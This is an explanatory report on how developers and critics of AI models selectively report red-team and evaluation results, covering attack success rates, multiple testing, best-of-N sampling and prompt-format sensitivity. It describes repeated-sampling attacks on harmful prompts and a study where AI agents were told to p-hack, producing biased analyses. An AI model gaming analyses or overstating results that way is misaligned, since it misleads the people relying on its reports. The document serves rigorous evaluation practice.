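# Selective Reporting of AI Red-Team and Evaluation Results by Developers and Critics

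## What selective reporting is and where AI tests leave room for it

Selective reporting means publishing some results of a study and leaving out others because of what they show. In artificial intelligence, the term applies mainly to two kinds of safety work, evaluations and red-teaming. An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or other programs, to make a model produce harmful or forbidden behaviour. A model's developer, the company or laboratory that built it, usually publishes the results of such tests when it releases the model. Critics also publish results. In this report, a critic is anyone who publishes findings of harm or weakness, including campaign groups, researchers, public bodies and rival companies.

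A red team might write 200 requests that a model should refuse and send each one ten times, producing a log of 2,000 replies. If the model complies in 60 replies, spread across 50 different requests, the developer can report that it resisted 97 per cent of attacks, since 60 is 3 per cent of 2,000. A critic with the same log can report that one harmful request in four got through, since 50 is a quarter of 200. Both figures are correct, but each side reports only one of them.

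Testers use the term "attack success rate" for two different measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful, but notes that published rates usually give the fraction of goals an attacker reaches, sometimes after many tries at each.

A developer publishes such figures in a system card, the report it releases with a model (some companies call it a model card or model report). Each figure depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, attempts and computing effort that a tester uses to draw a behaviour out of the model. The answers are often scored by another AI model, called a model judge, because reading many thousands of replies by hand is slow and expensive.

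### Flexibility, selection, publication bias and fraud

The choice between dividing by attempts and dividing by requests is an example of analytic flexibility, which statisticians also call researcher degrees of freedom. It is the freedom to choose among several defensible ways of running, scoring or analysing a test. Every tester has this freedom, and there is nothing wrong with having it. It becomes selective reporting when testers decide what to publish based on the results, for example when a team calculates both rates and publishes only the one that suits it.

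Publication bias operates at the level of whole studies. If a journal prefers striking findings, or a researcher drops a project after failing to break a model, the published literature becomes lopsided even if every paper reports its own data in full. Fraud means inventing or altering data. The developer in the example would have committed fraud if it had changed 60 successes to 16, whichever denominator it used.

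Some omissions are proper. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from an international network of government evaluators, advises testers to hold back questions about weapons, working methods for getting past safeguards, and part of any test set that later models might otherwise train on. A tester who withholds these regardless of the score is not reporting selectively. Because an outsider may struggle to distinguish this from selective reporting, the network still asks testers to describe the data and the set-up.

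P-hacking, the best-known kind of selective analysis, is trying different exclusions, measures or tests until one gives a p-value below 0.05, which many fields treat as "statistically significant". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. P-hacking need not involve bad intent. Collins explains in *P-hacking and the garden of forking paths* that it can multiply false findings even without publication bias. A related practice, which psychologists call HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"), is forming a hypothesis after seeing the results and presenting it as though it had come first.

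The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed how an analyst can go wrong after running only one test. If *y* is the data, *T* is the test and φ is all the choices about coding, exclusions and comparisons, a researcher doing a preregistered analysis fixes φ before seeing the data and computes *T(y; φ)*. A researcher who is "fishing" computes many versions and reports the best. In the case between these, the researcher runs one analysis, *T(y; φ(y))*, but its details depend on the data, so other data would have led the same honest person to a different analysis. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do this. When critics object, the researchers think they are being accused of fishing and reply, truthfully, that they ran a single test.

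Their illustration tests the theory that context matters by giving Democrats and Republicans a short mathematics test with questions about either health care or the military. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological; if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide where on a seven-point scale a Democrat begins and what to do with independents. Each decision is reasonable once the researcher has seen the data, but nearly any pattern would have confirmed the theory.

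The same thing can happen to people reading a red-team log. Suppose many of the 60 bad replies are speeches by a villain in a story the model was asked to write. The developer's staff decide that fiction is not harm and stop counting them. The critic's staff know that fiction is a common disguise for real requests, so they count them all. Both rules are sensible, but neither group would have thought of a rule about fiction if the log had contained no stories. *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (Gelman, 2016) argues that interpreting a p-value properly requires knowing which analyses the researchers would have done if the data had been different. Safety figures often come with no p-value, but the same problem affects any number that people define after seeing the data.

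The damage this does depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not matter much with large real differences, large samples and precise measurement. For example, a model that complies with nine in ten harmful requests will look bad under almost any scoring rule. In *People are missing the point on Wansink*, Gelman (2018) worries that the term "p-hacking" unfairly brands honest people as cheats, and lets others assume their methods are sound because they do not cheat.

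### The choices in an AI evaluation, from start to finish

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 such choices in seven groups: selection of the AI agent, its surroundings (tools, memory, standing instructions), prompts, experimental design, processing of responses, analysis, and reporting. The paper is about behavioural experiments on AI models, but most of the list applies unchanged to safety tests. The table below adapts the list to the order in which a tester makes the choices.

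| Step | Some defensible options | Vaccaro's group |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale, a pre-release version or an older one; low or high reasoning effort | Agent selection |
| Access | The model through its programming interface (API), or the consumer app with its filters and memory | Surroundings |
| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) | None, the developer's own, or one written for the test | Surroundings |
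| Prompt set | A public set, prompts by experts, or prompts reworked until they succeed | Prompts; design |
| Number of attempts | One, ten, or as many as the budget allows | Design |
| Scoring rule | Count any partial help, or only complete and usable help; a human or a model judge | Response processing; analysis |
| Exclusions | Drop, retry or count errors, empty replies and refusals | Response processing; analysis |
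| Comparison | The developer's last model, a rival's model, a web search, or nothing | Agent selection; reporting |
| Headline figure | Average over attempts, share of prompts, or the worst category | Analysis; reporting |

The access route matters because a model and a product are different things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface; a chatbot may also include content filters. A critic who attacks the bare model but writes about "the chatbot" is describing something they didn't test, as is a developer who tests the filtered app but writes about "the model". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also warns that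 different hosts may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities". It tells evaluators to record the host and to say whether safeguards were on.

Red teams also differ in their aims. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found thirteen ways the instructions vary. Some teams had thirty minutes and others two weeks. One instruction was simply to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Two exercises that test the same system for the same class of harm may therefore have little in common.

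A prompt set can also include prompts that don't fit its label, and a model that answers them is scored as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations.

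Chouldechova and colleagues found their clearest example of unequal attempts in a study of Llama 2, now an old model. The study's researchers reported that their new attack succeeded on 89 per cent of prompts and an established attack on 31 per cent. For each prompt, they drew 392 replies with the new attack and kept the one that a scoring model ranked highest, but drew only one reply with the established attack. That difference alone could produce a large gap, since a prompt that works once in a hundred tries will almost certainly work at least once in 392.

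The scoring method can change a reported result even when the model's answers stay the same. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a model whose answers a judge rated for alignment, with a cut-off at 30. The share of misaligned answers was 42.00 per cent if a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned and 26.87 per cent if it did not. Scoring each answer by a weighted average of the judge's possible scores gave 32.71 per cent under either rule, because few averages were exactly 30.

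The same judge can also reach different verdicts on the same case. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) reports that, across 378 wargame moves, running the same AI judge twice changed 2.9 to 6.1 per cent of outcomes when the judge could only adjust a rulebook's difficulty, and 13.5 to 15.9 per cent when it set the difficulty freely. Wargames are not safety tests, but a judge deciding whether an answer is "harmful enough" has similar freedom.

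Steady errors do more harm to comparisons than random ones. Let α be the true rate of harmful replies. The rate a judge will report, on average, is

reported rate = (share of harmful replies it catches) × α + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of 50 per cent and a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the reported rates can be 60 and 46 per cent. A developer could cite the gap as progress, or a rival could cite it as a scandal, even though the two systems are equally safe.

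Seemingly routine decisions about which attempts to exclude can change the result. If 400 of the 2,000 attempts in the imagined log had returned an error, counting them as safe would give a success rate of 3 per cent, while dropping them would give 3.75 per cent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using an average as the headline figure when the question is typical performance, and a worst-case figure when the question is risk. This is sound advice, but the tester can still choose which question to ask.

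Vaccaro argues that two features make selective reporting more of a problem in AI than in most sciences. Another run takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit and pay more people. Readers of the published paper also can't see which prompts or models were tried and abandoned. In her own simulation of 2,430 combinations of choices, the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than is usual in humans.

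A tester who gives up after one clumsy prompt will underestimate what a model can do, so the International Network recommends iteration, with the data split in advance. Evaluators explore on a handful of items, tune their prompts on roughly 70 to 80 per cent, and report only the score on the 20 to 30 per cent they have not yet looked at. The guidance covers automated capability tests but not red-teaming, where the same discipline would be harder to impose because a red team's task is to keep changing its approach until an attack works.

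### Whether it can happen and how often it happens

Many disputes between developers and critics arise because the two sides are answering different questions. One question is whether a model can produce a behaviour at all. A single genuine reply that others can reproduce is enough to show that it can. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it does not attempt to measure anything. The other question is how often the behaviour occurs, which requires the total number of attempts, a fixed scoring rule and a sample of prompts that resembles some real use.

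Neither figure from the imagined log shows how often ordinary users would encounter failures, because the red team wrote its requests to cause them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research laboratory, points out that a harm rate depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling as well as on the model. The rate can therefore change even when the model does not. A claim that a model can do something also depends on the test conditions. It may mean that the model can do it in one ordinary conversation, or only after thousands of tries with the safeguards off, and a critic who omits the conditions invites readers to assume the former.

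Developers can make the opposite mistake. Bengio and colleagues stress that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the red team had little access or time. A clean result is still evidence, however. Kaur calculates that for a harm expected about once in a hundred prompts, 520 prompts without a failure are stronger evidence than one observed failure, while for much rarer harms the observed failure is stronger evidence. A developer's low failure rate and a critic's proof that a failure can occur therefore do not refute each other.

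### What each party stands to gain

Developers want to release on time, reassure customers and satisfy regulators. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies under evaluation, in AI as elsewhere, have strong incentives to influence what the report says. But developers also have reasons to report unfavorable results. They lose trust if a reassuring figure proves wrong after release, and an alarming result can advertise how powerful a model is.

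Campaign groups gain press coverage, donations and political attention from a shocking example, but lose credibility if it is discredited. Safety researchers can publish a new failure more easily than a search that found none, though some also depend on developers for access or future jobs. Public bodies have a reason to find problems, because they must justify their mandate and budget, but also a reason to be tactful, because they need developers' cooperation to test models before release. Rivals benefit when a competitor scores badly, but must expect the same test on their own products. Security firms can sell products to address the problems they find.

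Except in the developers' case, these are inferences from each party's position, and none of them shows that a given result is false. But they do justify holding everyone to the AAIMES Network's rule that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer and any conflict of interest.

### Three remedies

Other sciences have met the same problem, and AI testers have begun to borrow from them. The International Network calls preregistration best practice, Vaccaro has drafted a template for it, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain how they handled flexible choices and which analyses they planned in advance. Practice is young: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent methods for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The remedies are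 these:

- Preregistration: record the question, method and analysis, with a date, before collecting the data.
- Multiverse analysis: run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results.
- Specification curve: plot the results of many such combinations in order of size, and test the set as a whole.

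## The arithmetic of choosing results after seeing them

All three remedies limit or reveal the number of results a tester could have chosen from. Elementary probability shows how much that number matters, and the calculation is the same whether the tester is careful or cynical.

### Many tests and one false alarm

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor in 20 categories of harm, and the two models are in fact equally safe. In each category the developer looks for a difference at the usual threshold, *a* = 0.05. The chance of a false positive, a "significant" difference where none exists, is then 5 per cent per category, and the chance of correctly finding nothing is 1 − *a*, or 95 per cent. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *k* of them correctly find nothing is 1 − *a* multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

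1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

For 20 tests this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Five tests give 23 per cent and sixty give 95 per cent.

Each category has a 2.5 per cent chance of a spurious improvement and the same chance of a spurious decline. The developer therefore has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" gain to announce, and a critic with the same data is equally likely to find at least one "significant" loss.

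The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5 per cent. But readers can apply the correction only if they know how many tests there were.

Real tests also overlap. If all 20 categories measured the same thing, the developer would in effect be running one test, with a 5 per cent risk. Most sets of tests fall between that case and full independence.

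### Four ordinary freedoms

Researchers usually make a few small decisions during a study rather than running 20 separate tests and publishing one. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated how often such decisions produce a false positive. They simulated experiments with a baseline design of two groups of 20 people. Every number came from the same normal distribution (the bell curve), so no group truly differed from another and any significant result was false. They analysed each experiment in several ways and counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05. The table shows the results from 15,000 simulated samples.

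| Freedom the researcher uses | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measures: test either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size: if 20 people per group show nothing, add 10 more per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Controls: adjust for gender, or test whether the effect depends on gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions: run three, then compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| Measures and sample size | 14.4% |
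| Measures, sample size and controls | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

No single freedom raised the rate above 13 per cent, but all four together raised it to about 61 per cent, roughly what 18 independent tests would produce. Three independent tests would give 14.3 per cent, but the three in the row on measures gave only 9.5 because the two outcomes were correlated. Frequent checking raised the rate more than the table suggests. A researcher who started with 10 people per group and tested again after each new pair, up to 50 per group, found a false effect 22 per cent of the time.

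In an AI test, the same four freedoms would be choosing whether to score replies for refusal or harm, adding prompts when a result falls just short, adjusting for prompt length, and leaving out one of three models.

Simmons and colleagues also tried the method on real students. They "showed" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger than listening to an instrumental track did (p = 0.040). Everything in their short report was true, but it left out a third song and the fact that they had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It also gave only the analysis that adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

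They rejected a Bonferroni-style correction for this kind of flexibility because nobody can tell which analytic choices, or how many, contributed to a particular finding. The joint test in specification curve analysis is a later attempt to solve the same problem.

### Picking the best of several scores

Picking the highest of several scores biases the published figure upward. Suppose *N* versions of a model have the same true score, μ. Each measured score is μ plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (the standard error). Any one score is right on average. The highest score, however, belongs to the version with the luckiest error, and its expected value is

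μ + *c* × σ

where *c* is the expected value of the largest of *N* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A table from the University of Washington gives *c* as 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 1.97 for 25. The lowest score is on average just as far below the truth.

If every version of a model has a true safe-answer rate of 90 per cent, each version's score on a 400-prompt safety test has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400), or 1.5 percentage points. A developer who publishes the best of ten scores will report 92.3 per cent on average, while a critic who publishes the worst will report 87.7. A developer gains the same advantage by testing several private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and publishing only the winner's score.

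The bias is smaller if all the versions answer the same prompts, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises every version's score equally. If the versions' errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, the best of ten is about 1.1 standard errors too high instead of 1.54.

Whether the versions really differ also matters. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) models the winner's expected true lead over the average version as its measured lead times the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between versions. If that share is 60 per cent and the winner scores five points above the average, about three of those points are real and two are luck. Choosing the top-scoring version can therefore be a sensible way to build a product even when its score is a poor estimate of how it will perform.

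Leaderboards have this bias even if every entrant submits a single model, because ranking favours lucky entries. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of the bias by repeatedly sampling a benchmark's tasks at random and re-ranking the models on each sample. It compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The top score was 79.2 per cent, of which an estimated 0.9 points were luck. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

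To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The average error for the top-ranked model was 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after. Their benchmarks measure ability and general answer quality, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies to any average over a limited set of prompts. The bias falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks.

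Tuning has a similar effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models and found that a prompt's score could be too high when it was measured on the same questions used to find the prompt, sometimes by enough to change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. A critic who rewords an attack until it works on 50 requests, and then reports its success rate on those 50, will overstate the attack's strength for the same reason.

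### Two true figures from one set of replies

Dividing by replies or by prompts, as with the imagined red-team log, can separate two reports even without any luck. Suppose the red team now sends each of its 200 prompts 25 times, and every attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success. About 100 of the 5,000 replies will be harmful, so the developer can report a rate of 2 per cent. The chance that a prompt fails on all 25 attempts is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 per cent. The critic can therefore report that the red team broke about 40 per cent of the prompts:

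1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

With 100 attempts per prompt, the critic's figure would be 87 per cent and the developer's would still be 2.

In this simple case, a reader who knows the number of attempts can convert either figure into the other. This conversion fails when some prompts are easier to break than others. The table shows three sets of prompts, each with an average success rate of 2 per cent per attempt.

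| Success rate per attempt | Broken within 1 attempt | Within 25 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every prompt | 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 0.1% on half the prompts, 3.9% on the other half | 2% | 33% | 54% |
| 20% on one prompt in ten, zero on the rest | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The developer's figure is the same in every row. For any given average, the critic's figure is highest when all prompts are equally difficult and lower when difficulty varies, because an easy prompt that breaks five times still counts as one broken prompt.

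Real prompts vary in this way. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attacks on several leading models of the time, using 159 harmful prompts. On each prompt, the chance of at least one success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts usually rose much more slowly, because a small group of prompts had extremely low success rates. The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B, on which attacks eventually succeeded for every prompt.

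Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a wider gap than the one between 2 and 40 per cent. They put 313 harmful queries, with no attack technique, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each query once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the queries. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per query, 74.0 per cent of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. If every random answer to every query had carried a 1.6 per cent risk, a few hundred samples per query would have produced a harmful answer to nearly all of them, so the queries that produced none in 10,000 must have carried a much lower risk.

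The number of attempts changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B when each query was tried only a few times, but to more queries after about 1,000 answers per query. A developer who scores single answers and a critic who counts the queries that produce at least one harmful answer over many attempts can therefore rank two models differently without either making a mistake.

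Succeeding on a high share of prompts is also weak evidence that an attack is clever. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied replies. They got at least one success on 83 per cent of the prompts. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, also with about 50 tries, though it used a different judge.

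When prompts differ in difficulty, attempts on the same prompt are correlated, because a prompt that has worked once is more likely to work again. They are also correlated if the model's replies vary little. If the model gives the same reply every time, 25 attempts are equivalent to one, and the critic's 40 per cent falls to 2 per cent.

The correlation disappears if the critic picks a new prompt at random for each attempt, so only the average success rate matters. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) considers both this case and repeated attempts on one query. A critic who makes 25 attempts, each with a randomly chosen prompt, has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success with any of the three sets of prompts in the table.

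Correlation makes the developer's 2 per cent less precise as well. The standard correction divides the number of replies by the "design effect", 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the number of attempts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the design effect for repeated attempts by AI models. If one prompt in ten succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the rest never do, ρ is 0.18 and the design effect is 5.4. The 5,000 replies then carry about as much information as 920 independent ones.

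Published reports do not always give readers enough information to make these conversions. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card omits how many of those replies were more harmful than a refusal. Readers can work out the rate per prompt, 1.2 per cent, but not the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience.

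### What a clean result leaves open

Zero failures is the most reassuring figure a developer can publish. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the answer is

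*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A run of 300 trials without a failure is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 1 per cent, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations.

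The rule assumes that the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they followed. If the judge in an AI test catches only 80 per cent of harmful replies, the limit after 300 clean trials rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent.

The trials must also be independent. If the 300 replies come from 12 prompts with 25 attempts each, and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 88 independent replies, and the limit rises to roughly 3.4 per cent. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial. A developer who counts every message as a trial will make a clean result look much stronger than it is.

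Selection also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer independently tests ten versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 40 per cent. The rule of three is valid for a version chosen before the test, but not for one chosen because it passed.

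### Small tests and wide searches

Developers often want to show that a new model is no worse than the last one, and a small test makes this easy. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Kaur calculated the power of eight public test suites to distinguish a harm rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent. It ranged from 15 per cent for a suite of 250 prompts to 59 per cent for one of 2,100. AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 harmful prompts, had a power of 23 per cent. If the harm rate rose from 0.5 per cent in the old model to 1 per cent in the new one, a developer using a test of that size would find "no significant difference" more than three times in four. Reaching 80 per cent power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. These harm rates are assumptions, and a test has more power when failures are more common.

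"No significant difference" can therefore be true even when the test had little chance of finding a difference. A confidence interval would show this. If both models fail on 5 of 520 prompts, the measured difference is zero, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1.2 to +1.2 percentage points. The new model's harm rate could be more than double the old one's, or much lower.

A critic looking for a single failure benefits from a large search. The chance of finding at least one failure in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, which is the multiple-testing formula with the model's failure rate, *p*, in place of *a*. If the model fails once in a thousand attempts, 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. One failure proves that the model can fail, but a search this large would find one in almost any model that is not close to perfect, so it is poor evidence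 that this model is worse than others. Kaur similarly argues that an attack that works 90 per cent of the time on both acceptable and unacceptable models does not help a tester tell which kind a model is.

Wide searches also pick up scoring errors. Suppose a model used as a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. Given 3,000 replies from a perfectly safe model, it has a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one. The critic can easily guard against this by reading the flagged reply and trying to reproduce it.

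### How often selection happens

These calculations do not measure how often developers or critics select their results. The 61 per cent in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues applies to a researcher who studies an effect that does not exist, uses all four freedoms and reports whichever result is significant. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how many of the effects studied are real and how much freedom researchers use in practice. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many articles nevertheless cited the Simmons paper as a sign that false positives in psychology were a high risk, or even common.

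Simmons and colleagues assumed that the vast majority of researchers try to be honest. They also cited a survey in which about 70 per cent of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at interim results before deciding when to stop collecting data. The survey is evidence about researchers' conduct, but it comes from another field and doesn't show how many findings changed as a result.

An outsider cannot tell from a single published score whether it was selected after the results were seen. A safety score of 97 per cent, for example, could come from one planned test or be picked from 25. Finding out requires either the unpublished runs or enough published scores for selection to leave a pattern across them.

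## Experiments that fix the model or the data and vary the method

Researchers can measure how much testers' choice of method can change their findings by giving the same data to many analysts, or by testing one model in many ways, and comparing the results.

### One football dataset and 29 teams

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from social science. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams used the same records, covering 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain. They commented on one another's methods before seeing one another's results, and could then revise their own methods.

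Twenty teams found that dark-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant difference. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.3 means the odds of a red card are 30 per cent higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position, height or club. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained the spread.

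The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and the highest was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Someone who wanted to deny any bias could have quoted one of the nine teams that found no significant difference, but no team found significant evidence that referees favoured dark-skinned players.

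The question was also ambiguous. One team could interpret it as being about the raw difference in red cards, and another as being about whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently. The second interpretation requires adjustments that the first does not, so some of the spread may come from teams answering different questions.

### AI agents in the analysts' place

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, dealt with this problem by telling every analyst which quantity to estimate. Their analysts were AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs its own code, so the researchers could repeat the exercise thousands of times. The agents analysed the football records, a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys. They used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news have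 policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely.

Four models ran the analyses, each under five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. The fourth told the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. Another AI agent then audited each run for invented results and unsound methods. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

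Even the approved analyses disagreed, and on the election surveys some estimates were positive and others negative. When the instructions encouraged p-hacking rather than calling the hypothesis implausible, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

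The audit rejected 57 per cent of the runs with the p-hacking instructions and 23 per cent of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap without closing it. The choice of auditor may also have affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, and it rejected 18 per cent of its own runs, compared with 26 to 48 per cent for the other three models. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, or the auditor may have been more likely to accept choices it would have made itself.

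Bertran and colleagues warn that AI agents may not make the same choices as human analysts. They also found that a detailed method can leave little disagreement. When they gave the agents one human team's documented method from the football study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's original answer.

### Prompt format, answer order and rankings

An AI tester can also change the wording or layout of a test while asking the same questions. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 open models, all now old, on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The researchers reordered the answers, replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, and changed the scoring method. A tester can score the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, compare the probabilities of the full answers, or show the model one answer at a time.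 Such changes moved some models up or down the ranking by as many as eight places, though mostly among small and medium-sized models. When the researchers shuffled the answers in three subjects, the top two models kept their places.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, describes an experiment in which Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of prompts. One Llama 2 model's accuracy varied by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was 6.4. Anyone who cites only the 76-point figure to argue that benchmarks are worthless is also reporting selectively.

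Newer models are less sensitive to how a question is presented, but it still affects them. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open ones in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions without changing the correct answers, by adding typing errors, surrounding the text with spaces or quotation marks, adding irrelevant context, or rephrasing. In the samples they checked, 99.8 per cent of the altered questions still contained all the crucial information. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

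| Model | Typing errors and other word-level changes | Padding with spaces or symbols | Added context | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change would lower scores less. Altered questions rarely produced much higher scores than the originals, so such changes are more useful to a critic who wants a low score than to a developer who wants a high one.

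Small changes matter most when models have similar scores. Among the six open models, a single alteration changed the ranking in 63 per cent of cases, though Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so random variation between runs may explain some of these shifts. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, its average loss from three of the most damaging changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

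The effect also varies from test to test. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish-language tests, includes five versions of each prompt. On one reading test, the average score across all models ranged from about 0.37 to 0.57 depending on the version, while on many other tasks the five scores were close together. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports that the effect of the text around a question ranges from almost nothing to larger than any other influence on the average score. It proposes a measure of this sensitivity and warns that testers could use it to search for formats that inflate scores.

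Nearly all these results come from tests of knowledge and ability. *EvalSafetyGap* raises the concern that they may also apply to safety scores, but presents this as something researchers still have to test. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests could be more or less stable than its answers to exam questions.

### The choice of judge

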